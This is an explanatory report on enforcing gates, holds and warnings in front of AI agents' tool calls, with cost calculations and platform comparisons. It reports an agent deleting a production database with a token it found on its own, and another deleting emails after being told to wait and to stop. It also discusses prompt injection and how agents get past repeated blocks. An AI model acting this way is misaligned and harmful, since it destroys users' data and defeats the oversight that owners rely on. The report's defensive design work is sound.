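### A production database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the company's founder, Jer Crane, had an AI coding agent working in a staging environment, a copy of the software where developers can test changes safely. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports, largely from Crane's account, that the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the request. The request deleted the volume, which contained the live database, in nine seconds.

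Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, confirms the main events and explains why nothing stopped the call. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The request was correctly authenticated, so the API carried it out at once, as it would have for any other program.

Crane reported that the agent had also erased the backups, while Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable on the website and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere for disasters. Railway recovered the data, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April. PocketOS could not have undone the deletion by itself. Before the recovery, its customers were missing reservations, and some could not find records for people who had come to collect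 a car.

A suitable gate would have held any request to permanently delete a production volume until an authorised person confirmed it. The gate would have had to be in Railway's API, because the agent contacted Railway directly and a gate on a list of approved tools inside PocketOS's software would not have covered the request. Railway also offers tokens that work only for one project or one environment within it, and using one of these could have stopped the deletion too.

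The gate on volumes would not have stopped an agent with database access from deleting the same data one table at a time, because that leaves the volume in place. The gate would also have allowed the volume to be deleted if somebody had labelled the production volume as a test volume, or if the person asked to confirm had clicked "yes" without reading.

Railway instead made the action reversible. Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they already did on the website. In Abdelwahab's simplified code for this kind of delay, the program delays each deletion by default, calculates when it is due and marks the volume as scheduled. Railway describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A delay gives monitoring enough time to work if somebody looks within the 48 hours. The retailer could similarly hold each announcement in a queue for an hour,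 but it could not delay an urgent payment or an email that a customer is waiting for.

### An inbox emptied despite orders to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her main inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She also told it "don't action until I tell you to," according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The agent began deleting and archiving emails anyway. She told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

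Yue thinks the inbox was too large. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, the agent's program replaces older text with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture as a lower-quality JPEG. The order to wait was part of the conversation, and Yue believes the summary left it out. She was not completely sure. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and that she wrote, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet."

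The size of the loss is also unclear. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes a researcher who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The agent's own message mentions hundreds of emails it had moved to the trash or archived, and people can often retrieve emails from either place.

The right check would have held every call that deletes or archives an email until Yue approved it, with the approval stored in the platform's own records, outside the conversation. Compaction changes only the text that the model receives, so it could not have removed this check. Ray's rule that an agent may not act after its user revokes access would also have helped. If "stop" had set a flag that a gate checked before each call, the gate would have blocked the next deletion.

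Neither check would have tested whether an email was worth keeping. If the agent had presented a list of 300 emails and Yue had approved it after reading the first ten, the gate would have allowed all 300 deletions. The stop flag could not have restored emails the agent had deleted before she noticed.

Her instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that was weak evidence that it would work on the large one, because the test never filled the context window. A gate on the delete call works the same way whether the inbox holds 50 emails or 50,000. After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into a memory file, which keeps its text through compaction. The rule is therefore less likely to disappear, but the agent could still break it, because it is still an instruction to the model.

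### Could better models or monitoring replace the gate?

Some people would conclude instead from these cases that the agents were not good enough. Models make fewer mistakes as they improve, while a gate still needs maintenance and still causes false blocks. Suppose the retailer's agent issues 300 refunds a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, by $200 on average. Those errors cost $60 a day. A model that gets only one in 10,000 wrong would reduce that to $6, so a gate might then cost more than it saves.

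This argument is good when mistakes are small and unrelated. It is weaker when a single mistake can be very large, because a lower error rate does not limit the size of any one error. A refund gate does limit it, by blocking any refund larger than what the customer paid.

Someone may also cause an agent's mistake deliberately. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training cannot guarantee protection against people who want an agent to misbehave. A model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and it has to work out which parts are commands from text that the stranger partly controls. They conclude that some input will always have a chance of passing for a real instruction. They don't claim that every agent will be compromised, and their proof doesn't show how large the chance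 is, so a well-trained model might resist nearly every attempt. But an attacker can keep trying, and one success is enough to cause a transfer that can't be reversed.

Better training also does not supply missing facts. Abdelwahab points out that an agent often lacks the information to tell which system is live. A gate can read this information from a volume's label, even if the model's text does not contain it.

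Crane anticipated the advice to use a better model and said he had done so. He had also written safety rules into the project's configuration. His experience shows that a leading model of spring 2026 could make this mistake despite such rules. It does not show how often that happens, because nobody counted the agents that met a similar problem and deleted nothing. Later models may do better.

Yue was monitoring her agent and noticed the problem, but could not stop it in time. Commenters quoted by Tom's Hardware suggested using a second OpenClaw to watch the first. If the second agent could only raise an alarm, it would have had the same difficulty as Yue. An agent able to block calls before they ran would be a model judge acting as a gate, and it would make the errors that such judges make.

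### Choosing an enforcement point

Besides putting a gate in the agent's own program, a gateway or the tool, a company can rely on the account or payment system behind the tool, such as a bank's spending limit or Railway's delay. The four places differ in which calls they can stop and which facts they can use:

| Enforcement point | Calls it can stop | Facts it can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
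| The agent's own program | Calls that this program runs | The user's approvals and any record the program can read | A programmer can remove it by accident, and other agents need their own copy |
| Gateway | Calls that any agent sends through it | The caller's identity and the call's arguments | Direct connections avoid it |
| Tool | All calls to that tool | The tool's own records | A different tool may have the same effect |
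| Account or payment system | All requests to that account | Balances, limits and the permissions of the access token | It rarely knows the reason for the request |

In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, Lambert (2026) describes a personal assistant he built that can update his notes and spending log, among other things. When the model proposes a change, the program queues the call and shows a confirmation box in his phone app. This is less convenient because the assistant cannot change anything while he is away, and any scheduled changes have to run as ordinary code without a model.

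He claims this kind of control would have stopped both the database deletion and the email deletion. That is plausible for the emails if the agent could reach the mailbox only through such a program. The claim is doubtful for the database because the agent sent its request straight to Railway with a token it had found, so a confirmation box in front of a fixed list of tools would not have appeared.

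The retailer can back up the refund rule in `pay` with a daily limit on the account. The bank has no information about lamps, but it can enforce the limit even if a programmer breaks the check in `pay`.

### Complete mediation and the agent's credentials

However good its rule is, a gate protects the retailer's money only if every payment passes through it. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, and Bhattarai and Vu trace the idea to 1970s work on computer security. To find unguarded routes, the retailer can start from the effect, "money leaves the account", and list every program and person able to cause it. Starting from the agent's list of tools would miss any route not on that list.

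The most reliable way to close a route is to keep its credential away from the agent. The bank password should be in the gateway or the payment tool, which uses it only after the gate has allowed a call. The agent's program then has no password to send to the bank, whatever the model writes. Bhattarai and Vu recommend dividing the system in the same way, with one part that reads emails and web pages and can only propose actions, and another that can carry out approved actions but never reads the original pages.

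The PocketOS token shows how a company can lose track of a credential. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when critics told Crane he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn’t give it access, it found it." This is a weak defense, because the agent could read the file and the token worked. A company has to count every credential its agent can reach, including those it didn't mean to hand over.

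Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a service with short-lived tokens that are not kept on the customer's disk. Customers choose which projects the agent may use, and the service offers a fixed set of tools. The retailer's `pay` was also a predefined tool, and it sent $600 for a $60 lamp, so Abdelwahab goes too far in concluding that an agent connected this way cannot go rogue.

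### The Command Gate theorem

Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem what a gate can guarantee. In their Command Gate, the model may propose only actions from a finite list of types, in a fixed format. Much like the gates of Reddy and colleagues, a function then allows or denies each proposal based on the action, its parameters and the context, such as who is asking.

If the verdict is "allow", separate trusted code turns the proposal into a real tool call. By the theorem, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is missing from A or for which σ returns "deny", provided that σ is deterministic, uses no language model and has complete mediation.

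The theorem follows almost directly from its conditions. Suppose a denied action did run. Under complete mediation, it must have passed through σ, and σ must have returned "allow", which contradicts the assumption that it was denied. In practice, a company can use the theorem to decide what to inspect. If a forbidden payment goes through, either one of the conditions was false or the code around the gate failed.

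The list of permitted actions also has to be specific enough to rule things out. A list that includes "run any command on this computer" is finite but rules out almost nothing, so Bhattarai and Vu exclude such open-ended actions. Critics may find that too restrictive for a general assistant. The researchers respond that every useful system limits its agent somehow, so it is better to write the limits down.

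The guarantee covers only permission. It still holds if σ contains a badly written rule, and an agent with permission to send email can send an insulting one. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that rules are difficult to design and that a cautious set will sometimes block legitimate work. Their February 2026 preprint contains no experiments with the gate, but it sets targets for such an experiment, including no forbidden actions, false blocks below 5% and a typical delay under 50 milliseconds.

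*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a similar design but makes more cautious claims about it. The software separates what the model proposes from what the surrounding program authorises, and for irreversible actions it relies on user confirmation, among other measures. The paper states that the software offers no formal guarantee of safety and still depends on secure tools and careful configuration.

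### Changes between the check and the action

A correct verdict can become wrong before the call runs. Suppose the model proposes the $60 refund for the lamp twice in one reply, and the platform processes both calls at the same time:

1. The gate reads the order record for the first call, finds that $60 is refundable and allows it.
2. The gate reads the same record for the second call. No money has moved yet, so it finds $60 again and allows that call as well.
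3. The platform pays the first refund.
4. The platform pays the second refund, and the customer has received $120.

Both verdicts were right when the gate gave them. The problem is the delay between reading the record and moving the money, which programmers call the gap between time of check and time of use. The platform can close this gap by reserving the money. It confirms that $60 is available and marks the sum as taken in a single database operation that no other call can interrupt. Nothing is then left for the second call to refund. If the payment fails, the platform has to release the reservation, or the customer will never get her money.

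A hold makes the gap much longer. A manager might approve a refund at ten o'clock and the platform might issue it at two, after a colleague has paid the customer another way. Lambert limits this risk by attaching a token to each approval. The token is valid for at most ten minutes and only for a call that matches the approved one byte for byte, so neither the model nor a person can use an approval for $60 to send $600.

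The token does not protect against changes in the records, though. The order behind the approved call can change, even within ten minutes, while the call itself stays identical. The platform should therefore run the gate again after the manager's approval, as part of the same operation that reserves the money.

### When the gate itself breaks

Sooner or later, the order database will be offline when the gate queries it, or the policy engine will take too long to respond. Without a verdict, a fail-open gate allows the call and a fail-closed gate refuses it.

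If the database is down for ten minutes, a fail-open gate lets through every refund requested in that time, including the $600 one, while a fail-closed gate holds them all and some customers wait a little longer. Failing closed is usually better for payments, posts and personal data, because the retailer can still pay a refund late but may be unable to recover one paid by mistake. Failing open is reasonable for saving drafts.

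Blocking a step can also cause harm. If a lamp turns out to be a fire hazard, a gate that delays the public warning for a day could do more damage than a badly worded post. Blocking a payment with a legal deadline could also do damage. For such cases, the retailer needs an employee who can act without the agent, under the company's normal rules.

Lambert's program treats every tool as able to change something unless the tool's description explicitly says that it only reads. A new tool therefore needs confirmation by default, even if nobody has decided yet whether it needs a check. That description has to be correct, because if someone marks a tool that sends email as read-only, the program will run it without confirmation. Lambert writes his own tools and can check their labels, but a company that connects to other people's tools should decide for itself which ones can cause changes.

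## How a blocking check differs from an advisory warning

A company that puts a gate in front of a tool call has to decide whether a failed check blocks the call or only issues a warning. If an agent tries to issue a $600 refund for a $60 lamp, a blocking check stops the payment. An advisory check warns that the amount is too high, but the $600 may still leave the account.

### What happens to the call

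The severities differ in what happens to the call, who learns of the problem and who can overrule the check:

| Severity | What happens to the call | Who receives the message | Who can override it | What the log should contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | It does not run | The agent, and the operator through the log | Nobody, for this call | The call, the rule and the facts that the gate read |
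| Hold | It waits | A reviewer, and then the agent | An authorised reviewer | The same, plus who decided and when |
| Advisory warning | It runs, or runs if the recipient continues | The agent, the user or the operator | Whoever receives it | The same, plus whether the call went ahead |
| Log entry | It runs | The operator, if anyone reads the log | There is nothing to override | The verdict that the gate would have given |

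A block is final for the call it stops, so no one can release the $600 request. A manager who wants to give the customer an extra $540 as an apology has to pay it another way, within managers' limits, or change the rule for every refund.

Like a hold, some warnings pause the action, such as the full-page warning a browser shows before it opens a website. But anyone who receives such a warning can continue, while only an authorised person can release a hold. If the customer could confirm her own $900 refund, the retailer's check would be a warning.

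*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes the rule browsers followed in choosing between blocking and warning. When an attack was certain, the browser showed an error page that the user could not get past, and when the alarm might be false, it showed a warning that the user could dismiss. By this rule, the retailer should block a refund that exceeds the price paid, because the order record proves that the refund is too large. A company may also want to block a doubtful call if the possible loss is large enough.

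### Warnings that reach only the agent

A warning is weakest when only the agent receives it, because the agent that the check was supposed to control still decides whether to proceed. Suppose the retailer's `pay` tool returns this message for the $600 request: "Amount exceeds the price paid. Send again with confirm = true to continue." The model has already accepted the customer's claim that she paid $600. It might look up the order and correct the amount, or resend the same request with `confirm = true`.

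An advisory warning can help with a slip, such as an extra zero, because the model gets a second chance to notice it. It helps less when something in the conversation caused the mistake, such as a customer's false claim or an instruction that an attacker hid in an email, because that text is still there when the model reads the warning.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, includes two advisory warnings. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that scans files, web pages and other tool results for hidden instructions. If the filter finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the text the agent is about to read. The second warning applies to subagents, which the main agent launches to do part of its work. When a subagent finishes, a classifier reviews what it did. If the classifier detects a problem, the main agent still receives the results, but with a security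 warning in front of them.

These warnings are reasonable because, in "auto mode", a model judge then examines the agent's riskier calls and can block them. A main agent that ignores the warning may therefore still be unable to act on what it read. The retailer's `confirm = true` is not followed by a check like this.

It is unclear how much the warnings achieve by themselves. Anthropic commissioned an outside company to try 72 attacks ten times each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But auto mode combines the warnings with the judge that can block, and Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even without auto mode. Measuring the effect of the warnings alone would require comparing the number of forbidden calls made by two otherwise identical groups of agents, only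 one of which receives warnings.

A block can also become a warning if the agent can get past it by repeating the call. The decision gate JevAct has this weakness because it lets a call run unchecked after two rejections. Claude Code instead stops the model after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session and asks a person to take over. If nobody is available, the program ends.

### Severity in four agent platforms

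Real platforms offer different sets of outcomes:

| Platform | Stops the call | Waits for approval | Lets the call run and records a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore | An active policy in an engine set to `ENFORCE` | Not among these modes | `LOG_ONLY`, for one policy or the whole engine |
| Gloo | Block | Hold | Not among its three outcomes |
| OpenAI's agent toolkit | A guardrail's tripwire, which ends the run | An approval request, which pauses the run | Only if the developer writes it |
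| Agentao | Deny | Prompt | Not among its three outcomes |

In AgentCore, two settings determine whether a policy blocks anything. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, each policy is either `ACTIVE` or `LOG_ONLY`, and the policy engine is in either `ENFORCE` or `LOG_ONLY` mode at a given gateway. The engine's setting takes precedence. A manager who sees "RefundLimit: ACTIVE" in the list of policies might therefore think the limit is in force, even though the engine is in log-only mode and the gateway lets every refund through. Log-only results go to the company's logs and metrics, and the reply to the agent never includes them.

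Gloo, a software company, checks agents' actions with a component called Trust Fabric, which returns pass, block or hold. The first enforced check that refuses an action ends the attempt, and the later checks are marked as "skipped" in the record. A check marked "not applicable" had nothing to do with the action. The distinction helps later readers of the record, because a skipped check might also have refused the action.

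Gloo holds an action that is otherwise acceptable but needs a person's release, and says that "A hold is not a soft pass." The platform creates an approval task for that person or reuses an existing one. A release covers only one concrete attempt, so a manager who releases one $900 refund has not approved the next one.

In April 2026, Gloo's documentation also described a trial phase, which the current page does not mention. For the first 60 days, the system only recorded a warning if a new agent exceeded its budget or fell short of a required trust level. Rules that blocked actions or required approval still applied. Warnings are useful at this stage because nobody yet knows what a sensible budget for the agent is, and enforcing a limit set too low would stop the trial. The drawback is that the budget isn't enforced during the period when the company knows least about the agent. To promote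 the agent to production, a team had to record its risk level, its owner, its degree of autonomy and whether it handles money, but not how many warnings it had received.

In OpenAI's toolkit, a guardrail halts a run by setting off a tripwire, which raises an error in the developer's program. The developer's code must then determine what the user is told. When a call needs approval, the run instead returns a list of pending calls and a saved state, and the developer's program approves or rejects each call and resumes from the same point. The program can store the state while it waits for a decision, so a manager can answer the next morning.

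OpenAI writes that "a person or policy" can approve a pending call. Its sample code prints "Approval required" and then approves every pending call automatically. That is fine for showing how the functions work, but if a developer copied it into the retailer's system, the hold would release every refund without anyone seeing it.

Agentao can allow a call, prompt for confirmation or deny it, and it records its decision before acting on it. If it denies the call, the model receives a message that the call was refused. If it prompts, the program in which Agentao runs has to confirm the call; otherwise, the model receives a message that the call was cancelled. Jin and colleagues put a fixed list of unsafe actions first, then restrictions for the current task, and then the rules that the user or the surrounding program has set. A user's "allow" can therefore skip a confirmation but cannot permit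 an action on the fixed list.

### When a block is worth more than a warning

A block prevents more losses than a warning, but its mistakes also cost more. A simple calculation shows when the extra protection is worth it. The figures here are invented:

- One call in 1,000 breaks the rule (p = 0.001).
- The check detects 90% of these calls (d = 0.9).
- It also flags 2% of good calls by mistake (f = 0.02).
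- A false block costs $30 in staff time and annoyed customers (B = 30), and a false warning costs $2 (W = 2).
- People heed 40% of warnings about bad calls (h = 0.4).
- L is the loss from a bad call that runs.

The net value per call, compared with having no check, is the expected loss prevented minus the expected cost of false alarms:

```
block:    p × d × L      −  (1 − p) × f × B
warning:  p × d × h × L  −  (1 − p) × f × W
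```

For a loss of $20,000, the block prevents 0.001 × 0.9 × $20,000 = $18.00 per call. Its false alarms cost 0.999 × 0.02 × $30 = $0.60, which leaves $17.40. The warning prevents only 40% of the $18.00, or $7.20, but its false alarms cost just $0.04. The same steps give the other rows:

| Loss from a bad call | Value of a block | Value of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $17.40 | $7.16 |
| $500 | −$0.15 | $0.14 |
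| $50 | −$0.55 | −$0.02 |

With these figures, a block is best for losses above about $1,040, and a warning is best between about $110 and $1,040. Below $110, both cost more than they save, so a log entry is enough.

The result depends heavily on false alarms. The rule that a refund may not exceed the price paid causes almost none if the order records are right. When f is zero, false alarms add no cost to either option, and blocking is better than warning for a loss of any size. A 2% error rate fits a rule that only approximates what the retailer wants to prevent, such as "no refunds over $300 to customers who joined this month", since many of those customers are honest. If the retailer can make such a rule more precise, it may be able to block where it could previously only warn.

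People might also stop reading the warnings, because most are false alarms. Out of every 100,000 calls, the check correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 1,998, which is about 22 false alarms for every real problem.

The calculation uses averages, which suits losses that the retailer could absorb many times. If one bad payment could bankrupt it, the retailer might reasonably block even when blocking is slightly worse on average. The 40% is also a guess, and the value of a warning depends directly on it.

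### How often people heed warnings

Measured rates of ignoring warnings vary widely. In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt counted 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox, using data from people who had agreed to share statistics. Users continued to the site after only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and fake websites, depending on the browser and the type of warning. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues later found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users dismissed about a fifth of malware warnings.

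Browsers also warn users when they can't verify a website's identity, and users clicked through these warnings much more often, 33.0% of the time in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. The design may explain part of the gap between the browsers. Firefox required three clicks to continue and then remembered the exception, while Chrome required one click and showed the warning again on every visit. The number of clicks can't be the whole explanation, because users heeded Firefox's malware warning more often than Chrome's even though it took fewer clicks to dismiss.

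The accuracy of the warnings may also matter. Nearly all the malware warnings were correct, whereas a website that fails an identity check is often just badly configured. Akhawe and Felt also found signs that people pay less attention to warnings they see often, and that technically skilled users ignore warnings more. Both findings suggest that engineers who see dozens of warnings a day may ignore many of them.

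*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial that compared advice with something close to a block. The trial began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals and concerned the blood thinner warfarin and a common antibiotic, which can cause bleeding when taken together. It randomly assigned 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. For one group, the ordering software rejected the second drug and displayed an explanation. For the other, a pharmacist phoned to warn about the risk, as was the usual practice.

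Clinicians did not order the drug again within ten minutes after 57% of the alerts in the first group, compared with 13.5% of the corresponding orders in the second. The short window may have favoured the software, since a pharmacist could phone later. The alert was also not a complete block, because clinicians could get past it by calling the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The alert's effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

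The hospital's ethics board initially doubted whether it was right to withhold the alert from half the clinicians, but later stopped the trial early because of the alert. Two patients received warfarin one and three days late, another waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment. A review of their records found no infection or clot caused by the delays. The trial didn't establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, so it can't show whether the alert did more good than harm. Strom concluded in HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", when there is no alternative.

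In the trial, the near-block changed behaviour far more than advice did, but its false alarms were serious enough to end the experiment. A retailer's mistaken block on a refund is usually much less harmful than a missed dose, which is one reason companies can block payments more freely than hospitals can block prescriptions.

### Holds and approval fatigue

The most relevant figures for agents come from the permission prompts in Claude Code. Before the agent runs a command, the program can ask the user for approval and hold the command until the user, acting as reviewer, answers. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Its earlier post gave 93%.

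A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of all commands. Testing whether users notice dangerous commands requires planting some among the safe ones.

Anthropic paid for an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work on programming tasks in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model judge in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

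The retailer's managers may do better than 13.6%, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. In an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings, which Akhawe and Felt discuss, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. The prompts also looked like any other permission request, whereas a gate can show the reviewer which rule was broken. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to make auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

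Data from real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do different work.

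If people catch so few bad calls, a warning is worth much less than in the earlier calculation. For a $500 loss, lowering the assumed catch rate from 40% to 13.6% reduces the warning's value from $0.14 to $0.02 per call. At 5%, the warning costs more than it saves, and no size of loss makes a warning the best choice.

The value of a hold also depends on how many bad calls the reviewer refuses. Suppose each review costs $5 in staff time and delay, and the reviewer releases all the good calls. The check flags about 2.1% of calls, so reviews cost about $0.10 per call checked. If the reviewer refuses 90% of the bad calls, a hold on calls with a possible loss of $500 is worth $0.30 per call, which is better than either a block or a warning. If the reviewer refuses only 13.6%, the hold loses $0.04 per call. For possible losses above $5,500, a block is better than a hold even with the more careful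 reviewer, because that reviewer still releases 10% of the bad calls.

Holds are therefore well justified when they are rare. *Invarix.Gate*, an August 2026 NuGet product page for a commercial gate for Microsoft's .NET software, recommends human approval for rare, irreversible calls, arguing that a person can release one with little effort and that operators uninstall safety software that blocks calls they wanted. For leaked passwords and keys it recommends an outright block, arguing that false alarms are rare and the harm comes too fast to wait for approval. This is a vendor's reasoning, not a measurement, but it agrees with the calculation.

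How closely people review a request may also depend on what they are shown. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task, but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in one.

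With 300 refunds a day and the error rates above, the retailer would hold about six a day. A manager can read six requests, especially if each shows the photographs, the price paid and the rule that caused the hold. If the retailer held every refund, the manager would see 300, and after the first 50 might approve the rest as routinely as the testers did.

A reviewer should not be able to release a payment by accident. NuGet's page describes an approval system that sends the reviewer a link to a confirmation page. Opening the link only displays the request. Mail filters and chat programs often open links automatically, so if opening the link counted as approval, one of them could release a payment before the reviewer had read the message.

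### Moving a rule from log-only to block

A new rule often has mistakes, so companies can first run it in log-only mode. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends this to avoid refusing legitimate requests. Companies usually create the policy as `LOG_ONLY`, observe real traffic, and change it to `ACTIVE` once the results look right.

The log must show both whether a rule applied and whether it would have changed the outcome. AgentCore counts both. Suppose a new policy forbids refunds to advertising sellers, and the agent requests one for $900. John's `permit` policy already doesn't allow that amount, so the request would have been refused anyway, and AgentCore records a match but no "decision flip". If the request is for $200, John's policy allows it but the new one would have blocked it, so this counts as a flip. AWS calls the number of flips the main signal for promotion, because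 a sustained zero means the policy will not block current traffic.

A count of zero flips does not show that the rule works. If the retailer set a limit of 50,000 in the belief that the tool counts in cents, but it counts in dollars, the rule will never match a refund and the log will show no flips. Before promoting a rule, the retailer should also send a request that the rule is supposed to refuse. AWS says that the log-only evaluation of a request can be incomplete, and it provides a separate count of such cases.

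How long to wait depends on the amount of traffic. The retailer's agent issues 4,200 refunds in two weeks. If the rule wrongly flags a fraction f of good refunds, the chance of no false flags among n good refunds is (1 − f)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−fn). This chance falls to 5% when fn is about 3. So if none of the 4,200 refunds causes a false flag, the retailer can be fairly confident that the rule wrongly flags fewer than 3 in 4,200 good refunds, or about 0.07%, as long as future refunds resemble these.

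The same two weeks of traffic provide much less evidence about whether the rule catches bad refunds. If one refund in 10,000 is forbidden, there is a 66% chance that those two weeks contain none. Forbidden refunds that the rule fails to match also look like all the others in the log, so finding them requires a person to check a sample of unflagged calls, or a set of test cases with known answers.

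For rules with a threshold, the company can use the log to choose its value. AWS suggests starting a content filter at a confidence threshold such as 0.7, collecting scores for days or weeks, and then having people classify examples with high, middling and low scores. In its documentation's example, the final threshold is 0.65.

In log-only mode, every forbidden call still runs. In the calculation for a $20,000 loss, running without a block costs an average of $17.40 per call, so two weeks in log-only mode would cost the retailer about $73,000. For such calls, it would be better to begin with a hold. The reviewer's decisions would then show which flags were false, much as the log would, and a careful reviewer would also stop most of the bad payments.

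Log-only mode can't show how the agent will respond to a refusal, so the retailer should keep monitoring the agent after the policy starts blocking actions. If something goes wrong, the retailer can switch the policy back to log-only mode without deleting it.

Returning a policy to log-only can make the system more or less permissive, depending on the policy. If the retailer does this to a `forbid` policy, the gate allows more calls. If it does this to John's `permit` policy, no active policy permits his refunds, so default deny blocks all of them.

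### Who may lower a severity

Changing a block to a warning can undo the protection as completely as deleting the rule. In AgentCore, one command can make the change by editing a single field, and the policy keeps its name and place in the list. The retailer's agent must not hold credentials that allow this. Some products also have rules against such changes. The Invarix gate includes a check that stops agents from editing its policy, log or licence, and auto mode's default rules block an agent from changing its own permissions.

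The user a check interrupts should also not have sole control of it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. For 5% of users, the rules covered every shell command, and another 43% had allowed programs such as Python that can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These users had a good reason to avoid the prompts, which were frequent and mostly about harmless commands, but their rules also covered harmful ones. Anthropic's auto mode now ignores the broadest of these rules.

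Some companies let administrators decide. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, still in beta, lets them choose one of three modes for each agent tool. The system then factors in the user's role and whether the tool reads, writes or deletes. According to its April 2026 documentation, Gloo required a special permission to create a policy, recorded every later change in an audit log, and let companies require a person's approval for changes to the rules.

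Letting many people raise a check's severity is safer than letting them lower it. Agentao's plug-ins, for example, can deny a call or turn an "allow" into a request for confirmation, according to Jin and colleagues, who list no way for a plug-in to turn a denial into permission. At the retailer, any employee could be allowed to put the agent's refunds on hold after noticing something odd, but only the finance manager, with a second person's agreement, could change the refund limit from a block to a warning.

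Exceptions should also be narrow. If a shipment of 200 lamps arrives broken and the retailer wants to refund postage as well as the price, the refund rule will block all of these refunds. The finance manager could add the postage to the refundable amount for those 200 orders and set an end date. The gate would still block everything above the new amount. Switching the rule to log-only for the afternoon would also let through a $600 refund on any other order, and someone would have to remember to switch blocking back on.

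## The gate before publication

Content is published when it becomes visible to anyone outside the group that prepared it. Examples include posting on the retailer's public page, making a private code repository public, and emailing every customer. A tool's name does not always show whether a call will publish anything. For example, a comment on a code project is public only if the project is. The gate therefore has to look up who can see the destination before it applies any other rule.

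Editing a post that is already public also counts as publication, because readers see the new words at once. A gate on `publish_post` does not check edits that the agent makes through a separate `update_post` tool.

### What code can check in a post

GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code, has built several publication rules into Agentic Workflows, a system in which agents do chores such as sorting bug reports. GitHub (2026) announced its public preview in June. Some of the following rules appear in GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, which documents how the system turns an agent's requests into real changes. The retailer could use all of them:

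- Channel and account. The gate compares the destination with a list. In GitHub's system, the person who sets up the workflow can name one repository or several. They can also enter `*`, which accepts whatever repository the agent names and so leaves nothing to check.
- Audience. The gate reads whether a post is for staff, customers or everyone. Making a repository public also exposes its old versions, so the gate has to scan those too, in case they contain a password that someone deleted last year.
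- Embargo. The gate compares the platform's clock with the release time of the product. Time zones cause mistakes here. If an embargo ends at 09:00 in New York and someone enters it as 09:00 UTC, the gate will allow an October post four hours early.
- Labels and disclosures. Code can look for the word "Ad" on a paid post, or simply add it. GitHub's system adds a footer showing that a workflow generated the text, but developers who write their own publishing code have to add it themselves.
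- Known secret formats. Many access tokens begin with a fixed prefix and have a fixed length, so a pattern can find them.
- Number of recipients. The address `all-customers@` is one recipient in the tool call and perhaps 40,000 people in reality, so the gate has to expand the list before counting. It also needs a running total, because the agent could send 40,000 separate emails.
- Approval. The gate looks for a record that an authorised person approved this post.

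Limits on the number of posts need the same care as limits on recipients. For example, a GitHub workflow that allows at most three pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) per run could still produce thirty over ten runs.

GitHub's code often changes the text in cases where the retailer's gate would refuse the call. It replaces links to unlisted websites with "(redacted)", and it alters most mentions of outsiders' usernames so that those people aren't notified. Changing the text would suit the retailer less well, because publishing "To return your lamp, go to (redacted)" is worse than publishing nothing.

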